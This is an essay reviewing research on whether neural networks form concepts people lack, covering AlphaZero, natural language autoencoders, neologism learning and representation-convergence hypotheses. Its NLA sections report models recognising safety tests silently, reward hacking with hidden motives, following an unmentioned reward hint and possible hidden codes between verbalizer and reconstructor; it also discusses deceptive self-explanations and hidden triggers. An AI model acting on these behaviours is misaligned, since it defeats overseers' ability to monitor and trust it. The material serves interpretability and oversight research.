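Schut tested how a new concept relates to familiar ones by checking which concepts tend to occur in the same positions. The concept behind the bishop move had its strongest links with "space", the amount of the board a player controls, and with "recapture". This suggests that it consists at least partly of ideas players already have. But the links are not very informative, because the analysis found 180,609 of the 625,681 possible links, or 29%. The links also don't measure how much of the new concept the known ones explain together. If a formula based on known concepts could predict the new vector's scores in fresh positions, we would have good reason to call the new concept a combination of them.

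A combination can still be a new concept. In chess, a fork is an attack by one piece on two others at once. Anyone who understands attacks can understand this definition, but a player who has learned to see forks will find moves that a beginner misses. Schut defines a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps with a task and can be passed on, so a useful new combination qualifies. Schut also argues that any description in ordinary words will make a new concept sound like old ones, since the words already have meanings. This is a fair point, but it makes the claim of novelty hard to refute.

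Another explanation is that AlphaZero uses the same concepts as people but ranks them differently. Schut suggests something like this when comparing AlphaZero's play with the grandmasters'. Players learn rules of thumb, such as bringing the king to safety early, that affect which ideas they consider. AlphaZero seems to give less weight to the number and value of its pieces and more to space and activity, and it switches more readily from one side of the board to the other.

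The Berlin defence shows how much such priorities can matter. Players long thought it was slightly worse for Black than the usual reply to the same opening, until Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, showed its value. McGrath and colleagues found that AlphaZero came to favour the Berlin quite early in one training run. Players had all the concepts they needed to describe the defence, but they had underestimated it. Priorities can also vary between training runs. Of four runs that differed only in their random starting points, two ended up strongly preferring the Berlin and two the usual reply.

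A third possibility is that some of AlphaZero's surprising moves depend more on calculation than on any concept. McGrath and colleagues found that the network, without the search, could often detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) reports that the network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine similar to AlphaZero, also looks ahead in certain positions. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) continues this work on a version of Leela that processes each square of the board separately, so researchers can examine one square's activations at a time.

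If AlphaZero's network does the same, a vector that separates good lines from bad ones could partly reflect the result of a calculation. The queen sacrifice would then be a move that the program calculated to be good, and two such moves might have nothing else in common. This would also explain why it is so hard to say what the puzzles share. But the student networks improved on positions they had not seen, so the examples must have taught them something that applies to other positions.

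Later studies have found more features in chess networks, but many of these are familiar. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) extends Schut's approach to Leela and tries to discover and classify new strategic concepts. According to *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), other researchers have used sparse autoencoders to recover the locations of pieces, and a related method to find tactical concepts. Researchers can check a feature for a piece's location against the board, but they have no such check for a strategic idea that no player has had.

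AlphaZero probably finds opportunities that the best players overlook, and those players can probably learn to see some of them. It is much less certain that these opportunities depend on new concepts. The unexplained patterns in the later layers leave the coverage claim in doubt. The expressibility claim also remains open, because Schut could explain individual moves in ordinary chess language but could not clearly say what they had in common.

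### From chess to science

Scientists would like to learn from networks in the same way. In *MIT Technology Review* in November 2026, Grace Huckins discussed whether they can. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) summarises the article, which is an excerpt from a forthcoming book on AI and science. Mario Krenn, a Tübingen researcher who works on AI for physics, expects computers to start producing solutions that physicists can't understand, probably in the near future. He calls this the "dystopia of future science", but thinks that new tools, perhaps also based on AI, could break such solutions into manageable pieces.

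Huckins presents the grandmaster study as one attempt to pass on what a network has learned. Kim, who worked on it, draws on the educational idea of a "zone of proximal development", meaning what a learner can't yet do alone but can do with help. Huckins notes that it is hard to judge how complete the grandmasters' understanding was.

The method would be harder to use in physics. AlphaZero's search produces better and worse lines of play for any position, and its preferred move can serve as the answer to a puzzle. A network that predicts how a physical system behaves may not produce rejected alternatives to compare, and checking its answers may take an experiment. Even in chess, the study's participants, who were among the best players in the world, failed to match AlphaZero on more than half of the later puzzles.

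Chess and physics also have different standards of success. A chess player who reliably finds stronger moves has gained something valuable, even if the player cannot explain why they work. Krenn says the goal of physics is to understand everything from first principles. Learning from examples to predict a network's answers, as the grandmasters may have done with AlphaZero's moves, would not achieve that goal.

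## Can models put their own concepts into words?

AlphaZero produces moves but no text, so the grandmasters had to learn its concepts from examples. Researchers have trained language models, which do produce text, to describe their own activations, and have asked them to explain new words that stand for learned concepts. Both methods produce fluent English, but the model may use the words differently than people do.

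### Turning activations into text

A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, resembles a sparse autoencoder, except that it rewrites activations as a passage of English instead of a list of features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained NLAs for three of Anthropic's Claude models. Each NLA consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study:

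- The **verbalizer** receives the activations for one token at one layer, in the place where it would normally receive a word, and writes four or five short passages about them.
- The **reconstructor** reads only this text and tries to reproduce the original activations.

Training adjusts both models to minimise the average squared error ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖², where *h* is the original list of activations and *ĥ* the reconstruction. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement, which makes descriptions that lead to better reconstructions more likely.

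This objective does not require readable text, and in some early runs the text became garbled even as the reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began by training both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which had to guess what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. They also penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far from the style of these summaries. Human concepts thus enter the method at the start, through Claude's guesses.

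The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²),

where *h̄* is the average of all the activations. Always guessing the average scores 0, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. If the squared distance from the average is typically 10 and the squared error is typically 3, the score is 0.7. The NLAs scored 0.3 to 0.4 after training on the summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 after full training.

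### What the descriptions revealed in audits

Anthropic used NLAs to examine models before release. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. That language appeared in the NLA descriptions long before the answer began, which made the researchers suspect faulty training data. They then found training examples in which the question had been translated into English but the answer was still in the original language.

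The descriptions also suggested that the model often recognised safety tests without saying so. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of such awareness in 16% of cases in a test of destructive actions while coding and 26% of problems in a standard programming benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. The figures generally fell when researchers made the tests more realistic. They also rose when researchers strengthened a direction associated with being tested, and fell when they weakened it.

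This is good evidence that the NLA detects something that differs between tests and real use. But *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) points out that the results would look the same if the activations represented only how artificial a prompt seems. So "the model believes it is being tested" could be the wrong human description of a real pattern.

In another experiment, researchers trained a model to exploit known errors in the system that scores its answers, then had an automated auditor look for the model's hidden motive. Without access to the training data, the auditor found it 12 to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% with other tools.

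Interventions provide some of the best evidence that the descriptions relate to behaviour. Opus 4.6 was asked for an odd number but saw a note saying that even numbers would be rewarded. It usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took the NLA's description, changed "reward" to "penalty" and ran both versions through the reconstructor. When they added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activations, the model gave odd numbers much more often. The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so it can't have worked simply by promoting that word. However, the model's behaviour in this test was sensitive to small changes in the prompt.

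Individual claims in the descriptions are often false. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that the Opus 4.6 NLA's accuracy was 64% for claims about a text's theme, 28% for claims about particular people or things and 24% for details. For example, given a text about Korean historical records, the NLA named a particular Korean chronicle that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the descriptions for themes and giving more weight to claims that recur over several tokens, which are more often true. They could check only claims about the text, so claims about the model's reasoning may be more or less accurate.

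### What is missing from the text?

A score of 0.6 to 0.8 leaves 20 to 40% of the variance unrecovered. Some of what is missing could be ordinary content, since the descriptions are under 500 tokens long and the scores were still rising slowly with more training. The unrecovered percentage is therefore not a measure of how many of the model's concepts are impossible to put into words.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found direct evidence that an NLA can leave out information it can express. They tested whether descriptions of activations from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, revealed a book's historical period or a plausible method for solving a maths problem. Performance on both tests improved early in training and then declined, even though the reconstructions kept getting better. The verbalizer evidently learned to express this information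 and then dropped some of it, perhaps for details that helped the reconstructor more.

The recovered part is also weak evidence for the expressibility claim, that people can put whatever a network represents into existing words at a usable length. If a description quoted the whole input, a copy of the model's early layers could in principle recompute the activations exactly, without anyone describing any concept. The length limit prevents this for long inputs, but a description of the last few words may be enough for a good score. In a side experiment, *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports a score of 0.67 for an NLA that began with only the part of each summary about the end of the text, and 0.70 for one that began with full summaries.

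Variance is also a poor measure of importance. Suppose one activation varies with the topic and has a variance of 9, and another shows whether the model has detected a lie and has a variance of 1. A text that conveys the topic perfectly but omits whether the model has detected a lie scores 0.9, even though the omitted information could be all that matters for a safety audit.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that a model may be unable to verbalize some information. Their example is a model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, which may be unable to describe the trigger even though other methods can detect it. We can't determine how common such cases are from an NLA's score.

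### Could the text contain a hidden code?

The verbalizer and reconstructor train together, so they could develop a code that people don't notice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, translating them into French and shuffling their passages. Each change reduced the score only slightly. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) had an unrelated model rewrite the descriptions from another NLA. This moved the reconstruction only 2.1% of the way towards the reconstruction for a different conversation.

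These results make a code based on exact wording or word order unlikely, but they are much weaker evidence against a code based on the choice of claims. Suppose a verbalizer always mentions a medieval fishing village when the text is about weaving. The reconstructor could learn to interpret "fishing village" as weaving. This code would survive a paraphrase and a translation into French, but it would mislead a human reader.

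*How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an experiment that comes close to this. The researchers trained one NLA for Qwen2.5-7B normally and another that started from summaries in which Claude had tried to make every statement false.

| Starting summaries | Variance explained after training | Claims judged true after training |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.7% |

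The NLA that started from false statements reconstructed the activations almost as well as the normal NLA, though its descriptions contained almost nothing true. The false claims may have served as a code. But the descriptions also tended to quote the last word of the text correctly, and the side experiment suggests that reconstruction depends mostly on that part. The model was small, and even the normal NLA was far less accurate than the one for Opus 4.6, so the result may not hold for larger models.

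A good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that a description is true. Šekrst and Geld illustrate this with a model that has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both identify Texas, but only the first shows how the model identified it. If both phrases led to the same reconstruction, training would not favor the more informative one.

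Denamganaï measured how well a reconstructor can distinguish true descriptions from false ones. In all 320 comparisons, it ranked an NLA's description of the right activations above a description from another conversation. But when the alternative was the same description with one claim made false, it ranked the original higher only 60.2% of the time, which could easily be chance given 35 comparisons and a standard error of 6.7 percentage points. Bazzani and Mossing reduced the number of false claims by rewarding true ones briefly at the end of training. Doing so throughout training made the descriptions vague.

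### The case for new words

NLAs describe everything in existing words. Hewitt and colleagues argue in their position paper that these words are not enough, because people and machines have different concepts even where the two seem to agree. They also doubt that larger models will remove this difference.

A familiar word can mislead, as with the sentiment neuron from the first section. Someone who calls it "sentiment" will expect it to behave like the human concept and may not look for cases where it doesn't, which Hewitt and colleagues describe as confirmation bias. A new name doesn't explain how the neuron's concept differs from the human one, but it reminds researchers to find out.

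A useful word also needs the right level of detail. A full record of a network's calculations is too specific to reuse, while "AlphaZero doesn't mind giving up material" leaves out too much to help anyone control or trust the program. Chess players solved a similar problem by inventing words such as "fork" and "pin" for common patterns.

Hewitt and colleagues argue that a long description in existing words doesn't work as well as a new word, because such descriptions are cumbersome and hard to combine with other words. The word "house", for example, lets English also have "houseboat" and "courthouse".

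This is a good argument that new words are convenient, but it doesn't show that existing words are insufficient. Someone who has never seen a house still needs a description or some examples before the word "house" is useful. Hewitt and colleagues themselves say that being able to refer to a concept is different from understanding it. New words would make machine concepts easier to discuss, but only after people had learned what the words mean.

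### Teaching a model a new word

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested a way to create such words. A language model represents each token in its vocabulary by a list of numbers called an embedding. Neologism learning adds one token and trains only its embedding:

1. Give the new token the embedding of an unrelated existing word.
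2. Collect questions and add a request to each, such as "Give me a ~ answer", where ~ is the new word.
3. Pair each question with a response that shows the concept and one that doesn't.
4. Adjust the new embedding to make the first kind of response more likely. Everything else in the model stays frozen, so it behaves as before whenever the new word is absent.

The researchers then ask the model what the word means. Its answer may be wrong, so they check it with what they call plug-in evaluation. They replace the new word in the prompt with the model's description and see whether the responses change in the same way.

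*Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* describes an early experiment that trained a word on single-sentence answers and then asked Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, for synonyms. One of its suggestions was "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" cut the average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, even though the suggestion had looked like a mistake. A request for a tiramisu recipe produced little more than "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The word also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger model, cutting the median length from 37 sentences to 4. According to the paper, asking Gemma directly for a single-sentence answer doesn't produce the same terse tone.

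Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym because it means a terse answer to models but not to people. The example shows that a model can use an ordinary English word in a way that people would misunderstand, but it doesn't reveal a machine-only concept, since people are familiar with terse answers. An NLA's text could also contain such words. The reconstructor might interpret them correctly when a human reader would not, because it and the verbalizer start as copies of the same model.

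The main experiments used seven concepts. The score is the share of the gap between the model's normal responses and the training examples that a word or description closes:

(result − normal) / (training examples − normal).

The training examples for single-sentence answers averaged 1.2 sentences, so "lack" scores (15.8 − 42.9) / (1.2 − 42.9), or 65%. The table compares the new words with one-word synonyms that the model suggested and with long descriptions based on its answers to a questionnaire.

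| Concept | New word | Long description | Most common synonym | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | −1% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 36% | 58% |
| Single sentences | 98% | 98% | 86% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 23% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% | 24% |
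| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% | 39% |

The long descriptions work surprisingly well, given that nobody trained the model to describe the words. For the word trained on wrong answers, Gemma wrote that these answers show "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt".

However, a high score doesn't mean that the description is accurate. The long description for wrong answers scored 127%, so it produced worse answers than the training examples did. But it specified random words, incomplete sentences and spelling mistakes rather than clear but incorrect answers. Another problem is that Gemini wrote the final descriptions by summarising Gemma's answers to twelve questions, and those answers could themselves show the concept. If Gemma's answers were full of flattery, for example, Gemini could describe the flattery even if Gemma had never mentioned it. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that something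 similar happened with "like".

Another problem is that some of the lists of synonyms probably reflect the word the embedding started from more than the concept the model learned. The embeddings for the three concepts about length started from "accurate", and the suggested synonyms for short answers included "exact", "precise" and "accurate" itself. The embedding for frequent use of "like" started from "single", and its synonyms were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". Asking for an "accurate" answer still closed 27% of the gap for short answers, so an unexpected word can shorten responses without really being a synonym for brevity. Not every word has this effect, since "record", another suggested synonym for single-sentence answers, scored 0%.

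People already had all seven concepts. In a further experiment, which came closer to a machine concept, the researchers trained a word on answers that Gemini gives a higher probability than a reference answer. With this word, 67% of Gemma's responses had the property, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead. The researchers also trained the word together with words for short answers and for answers with many numbers. When they prompted Gemma for all three properties at once, the new words scored 0.48 and examples scored 0.39 on a combined measure where 1 is perfect.

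A new word can therefore convey a complicated property to a model better than a few examples can. But people who use the word successfully may still not know what makes an answer more probable for Gemini.

In an earlier experiment described in the position paper, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim trained such a word on responses that a Gemma model had rated highly. Asking for an answer that was "extremely good" in this sense produced enthusiastic, richly worded text, and asking for one that was "extremely not good" produced a refusal. Gemma rated the first kind of response 3.8 out of 5 on average and the second kind 3.2. From these examples, people can begin to work out what Gemma rates highly and describe it in ordinary words.

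### Learning concepts through conversation

A person may need more than a single description to learn an unfamiliar concept. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that models should teach people through conversation. The model would track what the learner knows, offer explanations without being asked and adjust them as the learner improves.

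Their imagined example is a version of AlphaZero that can talk. It might find that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positions, and then introduce a concept called "super_chess_37" through puzzles chosen for that player. Unlike the grandmasters in the AlphaZero study, the player could ask questions. To test what the player had learned, researchers would ask the player whether the concept applies in new positions and compare the answers with the model's.

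Conversation has serious risks as a way to understand a model. A deceptive model could give a convincing but false explanation, and its knowledge of the person it is talking to might help it do so. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that methods which inspect the network directly may be better for safety-critical work. They suggest combining conversation with inspection by changing a model's activations while it explains itself, so that researchers can look for contradictions. Even an honest model may leave out important behaviour, since a conversation covers only what the person or the model brings up.

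Such teaching is also hard to evaluate. Learners and conversations vary, so researchers can't easily repeat an experiment or isolate what helped. Language models could stand in for human learners in early tests, but people may still be unable to learn a concept that one model can teach another.

The most basic problem is that models often don't know why they behave as they do. Kim and colleagues compare them to native speakers who use grammar correctly but can't explain its rules. Bazzani and Mossing measured a gap of this kind in Qwen3-8B. They asked it to identify a blogger's age group, the period of a book or an essay writer's native language, using 32 wordings of the question. For almost every wording, it did better when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. The activations contained information that the model could not reliably report when asked,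 although all three properties have ordinary human names.

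## Should we expect networks and people to form the same concepts?

The more a network's concepts differ from people's, the more new words or lessons people need to understand it. Some researchers expect the concepts to be similar, at least for everyday things, because people and networks learn about the same world. Others expect them to differ more as networks improve.

### Summaries that many learners could find

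John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis. As he set it out in 2021 in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, it has three premises:

1. Most physical systems have a short summary that contains everything about them that matters far away.
2. These summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language.
3. Many kinds of learner will find roughly the same summaries.

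One of his examples is a gear. It consists of a vast number of vibrating atoms, but predicting what the rest of the gearbox does requires only the angle through which the gear has turned. If a gear with 20 teeth turns 90 degrees, the 40-tooth gear it drives turns 45, whatever the individual atoms are doing. A learner with limited memory therefore has good reason to track the angle and ignore the atoms. The gear's motion is also easy to discover because it shows up in many places. *Abstractions as Redundant Information* points out that someone who knows how fast the gear is rotating can predict the motion of many patches of metal on it.

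*Natural Latents* (2025) turns these ideas into mathematical conditions. Roughly, the summary must account for all the information the parts contain about one another, and an agent must be able to work out the summary from different parts. The paper proves that two agents are guaranteed to be able to translate a concept between them if and only if these conditions hold. The agents still have to work out which words refer to which summaries, and the proof does not establish how much of the world meets the conditions.

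There may also be several good summaries of the same thing. A commenter on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* distinguishes the claim that useful abstractions exist from the claim that each phenomenon has only one natural set of them, and cites competing scientific schools as evidence against the second claim. Only the second claim, if true, would ensure that a network's concepts match ours. Replying to a related worry, Wentworth says that information at a distance is more a property of the universe than of the observer.

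Wentworth seems right once someone has decided what to predict. But a mechanic who wants to predict when the gear will break needs to know about a hairline crack that doesn't affect the gear's angle. Learners with different goals may therefore need different summaries of the same object. Wentworth treats the hypothesis as an empirical claim, and he wrote in 2021 that the tools to test it did not yet exist.

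### Do networks agree with one another?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, whether they learn from pictures or from text. It argues that they converge because fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and training favours simple solutions.

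They also prove a version of the claim for an idealised world. Suppose a network learns to tell whether two observations occurred close together. For some common training methods, the best similarity score for observations *a* and *b* is, up to a constant,

log [*P*(*a* given *b*) / *P*(*a*)].

If snow appears in 1% of all scenes but in 8% of scenes near a ski lift, the score for snow and ski lifts is log 8, or about 2.1. If every event has exactly one picture and one caption, any two pictures occur together as often as their captions do, so a network trained on the pictures and one trained on the captions should learn the same similarities. Real captions leave things out, and Huh and colleagues accept that the proof does not cover such cases.

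Researchers can measure agreement by giving pictures to a vision model and the matching captions to a language model. For each item, they find its *k* nearest neighbours in each model and calculate the share that the two lists have in common. If *k* is 3 and the lists are items 4, 7, 9 and items 7, 9, 12, that item's score is 2/3. The overall score is the average across all items.

Better language models agreed more with vision models. Among 78 vision models, those that could solve more tasks were more similar to one another. But the highest score between language and vision was only about 0.16. Chance would give about 0.01 with ten neighbours and 1,024 pairs, so the agreement is real. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between that score and perfect agreement is noise or a major difference.

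The small collection probably made the models look more alike than they are. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) found in *Back into Plato's Cave* that the score for one pair of models fell from 0.135 to 0.008 when the number of items to choose from rose from 1,024 to 15 million. In a small collection, both models may pick the same car because it is the only similar one. In a large collection, the vision model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same model of car. Agreement between two vision models did not fall this way.

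A score of 0.008 is still far above chance for such a large collection. Koepke and colleagues reply that identical representations would agree at every level of detail, and conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the details differently. They also found that scores improve with better language models but level off for recent ones.

Network size can inflate other measures of similarity. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities between all pairs of items, tends to give higher scores to networks with more neurons per layer, even when they have nothing in common. Researchers also often report the best match among all pairs of layers, which gives deeper networks more chances of a high score.

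Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions and recalculating the scores. They set a threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, and rescaled each raw score *s* above τ to (*s* − τ)/(1 − τ). For example, a raw score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 becomes 0.17. After this correction, the correlation with the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for CKA but stayed near 0.85 for the nearest-neighbour measure. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models increasingly agree on which items are neighbours but not on the overall arrangement. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) replies that correcting the best score among many layers can itself remove the trend, so whether the overall arrangement converges remains an open question.

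Some similarity between models may not come from learning. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), language models with random weights had a CKA similarity score of 0.864, higher than the 0.612 for trained models. The models' shared design evidently accounts for much of the score.

There is therefore fairly good evidence that networks agree on broad categories, but only weak evidence that they share a single representation. Networks could also agree with each other without agreeing with people. Huh and colleagues do give one example that includes people. When colours are arranged by how often they occur together in pictures or in text, the arrangement is roughly the same as in human colour perception.

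### Learning from human language

A further reason to expect language models to share human concepts is that they learn from text people wrote. Grouping situations as the writer did helps a model predict how a sentence about jealousy will end, even if jealousy doesn't correspond to any category in physics. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* accepts parts of the view that learning a language means learning the concepts its words express.

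Training on human text is a separate reason from Wentworth's to expect networks to share our concepts. If it is the main cause, networks that learn without human text should share fewer of them. AlphaZero represented many human chess concepts without seeing a human game, so human examples can't be the only cause. But people invented the rules of chess, and the concepts that help a player under those rules may be unusually easy to rediscover.

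Even fluent English doesn't guarantee that a model uses every word as people do, as Gemma's "lack" showed.

### How similar are human and model concepts?

Several recent studies compare models directly with people. In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) asked each of 77 models 35,000 questions about 128 objects, such as whether a lion is more like a car or a banjo. They used the answers to place the objects on a 30-dimensional map, where similar objects are close together. They then compared this map with one based on 4.7 million judgments by 12,340 people, who had picked the odd one out of three objects.

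The score is the share of the human map's variance that the model's map explains after the best rotation, shift and rescaling. Models trained to follow instructions matched people significantly better than models without this training. The number of parameters had limited influence.

In *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, Hong, Shao and Feng (2026) compared how twenty people and five language models rated 766 Mandarin words on ten dimensions. Larger models were closer to people, but with only five models, which also differed in other ways, this is weaker evidence about size than the study of 77 models. People and models differed most on animacy, emotion and socialness. Both sets of ratings helped predict how closely the brain activity of 22 listeners followed that of a storyteller.

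In other studies, agreement between people and models also depends on the kind of concept. *How well do large language models mirror human cognition of word concepts?* reports rank correlations between human and model ratings above 0.82 for how concrete a word is, but below 0.45 for arousal (how exciting or calming it is). In *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026), correlations for sarcasm and recent slang were between 0.55 and 0.75, lower than those between people. By contrast, *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* found that models based on language models best matched people's judgments of which scenes are similar.

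A model's ratings can correlate highly with people's ratings and still differ from them. If people rate three words 2, 4 and 6 for how easy they are to picture, and a model rates them 5, 6 and 7, the rank correlation is perfect. But the model rates all three as easy to picture, while people rate the first as hard. The study of word ratings found a similar mismatch. Models ranked words for ease of picturing much as people did, but spread their ratings differently along the scale.

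Even identical answers would not show that the concepts are the same. A person who recognises sweaters by their sleeves and a network that recognises them by a fine texture could always pick the same odd one out in ordinary photographs but would disagree about a plastic sweater. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* makes the general point that a system can reach human-like judgments through entirely non-human representations. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similarity between representations cannot establish what they represent, and suggests studying how a system uses them in a task.

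These comparisons also take their items from human words. A machine-only concept could affect how a model groups lions and banjos, but it would not appear as an item of its own. The scores therefore measure how models arrange concepts people already have, and are poor evidence for the coverage claim.

### Reasons to expect differences

One argument against convergence, which Huh and colleagues acknowledge, is that networks that receive different information can't form identical representations. For example, a description doesn't convey everything about seeing a total eclipse, and a picture can hardly express "I believe in the freedom of speech". Koepke and colleagues compare models to animals with different senses, such as a tick that senses differences in temperature and a bat that senses echoes.

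Whether networks and people form the same concepts may also depend on their goals. Huh and colleagues expect convergence only among systems that perform many tasks, because a specialised system may do better with shortcuts that are useless for other tasks. Memory limits may also lead people and networks to form different concepts. People need short summaries partly because they can keep only a few things in mind at once. A network that can weigh 50 weak signs in an X-ray at once would benefit less from replacing them with a single concept.

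A network that outperforms people may need concepts that people lack. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* argues that this is more likely in some areas than others. Our concepts of physics are very different from those of the ancient Greeks, but our concept of a dog is much the same, and there may be no better way to recognise dogs than by the features people use. More advanced systems would therefore probably share our everyday concepts but form new ones for physics, mathematics and specialised tasks.

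Hewitt and colleagues argue that the gap between human and machine concepts could appear to narrow while models approach human ability, but will probably widen once models can do things that people can't. They therefore reject what they call automatic convergence, the view that further scaling will eventually close the gap because the overlap has grown as models progressed from barely coherent paragraphs to good poetry and code. They also expect adversarial examples to persist, and note that changing one meaningless word in a prompt can drastically change a model's response.

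This is a good reason not to assume the trend will continue, but it doesn't show that the gap will widen. Better training might reduce the sensitivity to meaningless words. The chess studies also suggest that a program can outperform people by calculating further or by weighing familiar concepts differently.

### Olah's conjecture

Both sides could be right about different stages of progress. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Evan Hubinger (2019) reports a conjecture by Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI. Hubinger stresses that the account is his own interpretation.

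Olah expects very simple models to be easy to understand, since people can read their few numbers directly. He expects somewhat larger models to be harder, because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and rely on confused substitutes. As models improve toward roughly human ability, their concepts should become clearer and closer to human ones. Beyond that point, he expects the concepts to stay clear but become increasingly alien, making models harder to understand again. His evidence for the improvement before that point was that InceptionV1 was easier to interpret than the earlier and weaker AlexNet.

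Later evidence partly supports the idea that interpretability rises with capability. In Cammarata's experiments, neurons in larger image classifiers covered narrower categories. But he also got far more interpretable neurons from a better design of the same size, so capability can't be the only cause. Parameter count had limited influence in Studdiford's study, which also suggests that size alone does not make models more human-like.

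The final fall is harder to test. The chess studies found some human concepts harder to read in deeper layers, but this compares layers within one network, while Olah's conjecture is about weaker and stronger networks. Probes could still read Stockfish's overall evaluation from AlphaZero as it became stronger, though the network may have added concepts that the probes couldn't detect. A better test would apply the same methods to a series of chess networks ranging from beginner to superhuman strength.

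Even if networks' concepts become alien, they might not become harder to interpret in practice. Hubinger suggests that the final fall in interpretability may only reflect the limits of an unaided human overseer. With help from AI systems, interpretability might level off or keep rising.

### The Principle of Explanatory Optimism

Whether such help could be enough is the subject of a conjecture by Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They call a machine-only concept alien if it affects the network's computation but people can't understand it even with effort, translation and good explanations. (The philosopher Donald Davidson doubted that a wholly untranslatable scheme of concepts is even a coherent idea.)

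Their Principle of Explanatory Optimism has two versions. The strong version is that people can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence within some "explanatory complexity class". The weak version is that they can understand most of its important behaviour. Both allow people plenty of time, memory aids and other tools. The principle could therefore be true even if the coverage and expressibility claims are false, because people could learn concepts they don't yet have or invent words for them.

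The idea of a complexity class comes from an analogy with computers. A universal computer can simulate any other, given enough time and memory, and perhaps some minds can likewise understand any other mind in their class. Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave both the definition of the class and the proof to future work. Without a definition, the principle is hard to refute, because any system that people failed to understand could belong to a different class.

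They argue that mechanistic interpretability needs at least the weak version to be true, because the field aims to explain a network's computation step by step, not just predict its output. If most of the concepts in those steps were incomprehensible, the explanation would have gaps throughout. They offer no argument that either version is true.

The weak version would be enough to understand how a network usually behaves, but not to rule out rare dangerous behaviour. If people could understand the concepts behind 99.9% of a model's answers, they would still be unable to explain 1,000 out of a million, and the harmful ones might all be among them.

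An even weaker principle, that people can understand some of the concepts involved in some important behaviours, would be enough for finding particular faults. Anthropic's researchers used descriptions to trace Claude's unexpected answers in Russian to faulty training data, even though the descriptions were often wrong in detail. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that how precise an explanation must be depends on its purpose. Their principle therefore seems necessary for a nearly complete explanation of a network, but not for all useful work in mechanistic interpretability.

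## Could there be concepts that no human could grasp?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi hope that networks have few or no alien concepts that matter to their behaviour. Some philosophers have argued that the idea of a concept beyond all human understanding doesn't even make sense. Others think it would be remarkably lucky if human minds could grasp everything.

### Davidson on untranslatable languages

Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, attacked the view that different peoples or periods organise experience with different systems of concepts. Such systems are called conceptual schemes. Translation between two languages might fail totally, so that no significant range of sentences in one has a counterpart in the other, or it might fail only for some sentences. His argument against total failure runs roughly as follows:

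1. Two groups have different conceptual schemes only if their languages can't be translated into each other.
2. To say that some creatures have a language we can't translate, we need a test for being a language that doesn't depend on translation.
3. The usual test is that a language organises the world or our experience of it, or else fits it.
4. Organising doesn't give us the test. A person can organise a closet only by arranging the things in it, so a language that organises the world must pick out separate things, and such a language would be very like ours.
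5. Fitting doesn't give us the test either. A theory that fits all possible evidence is just a true theory, so an alien scheme would have to be "largely true but not translatable".
6. We don't understand what it is for sentences to be true independently of translation.
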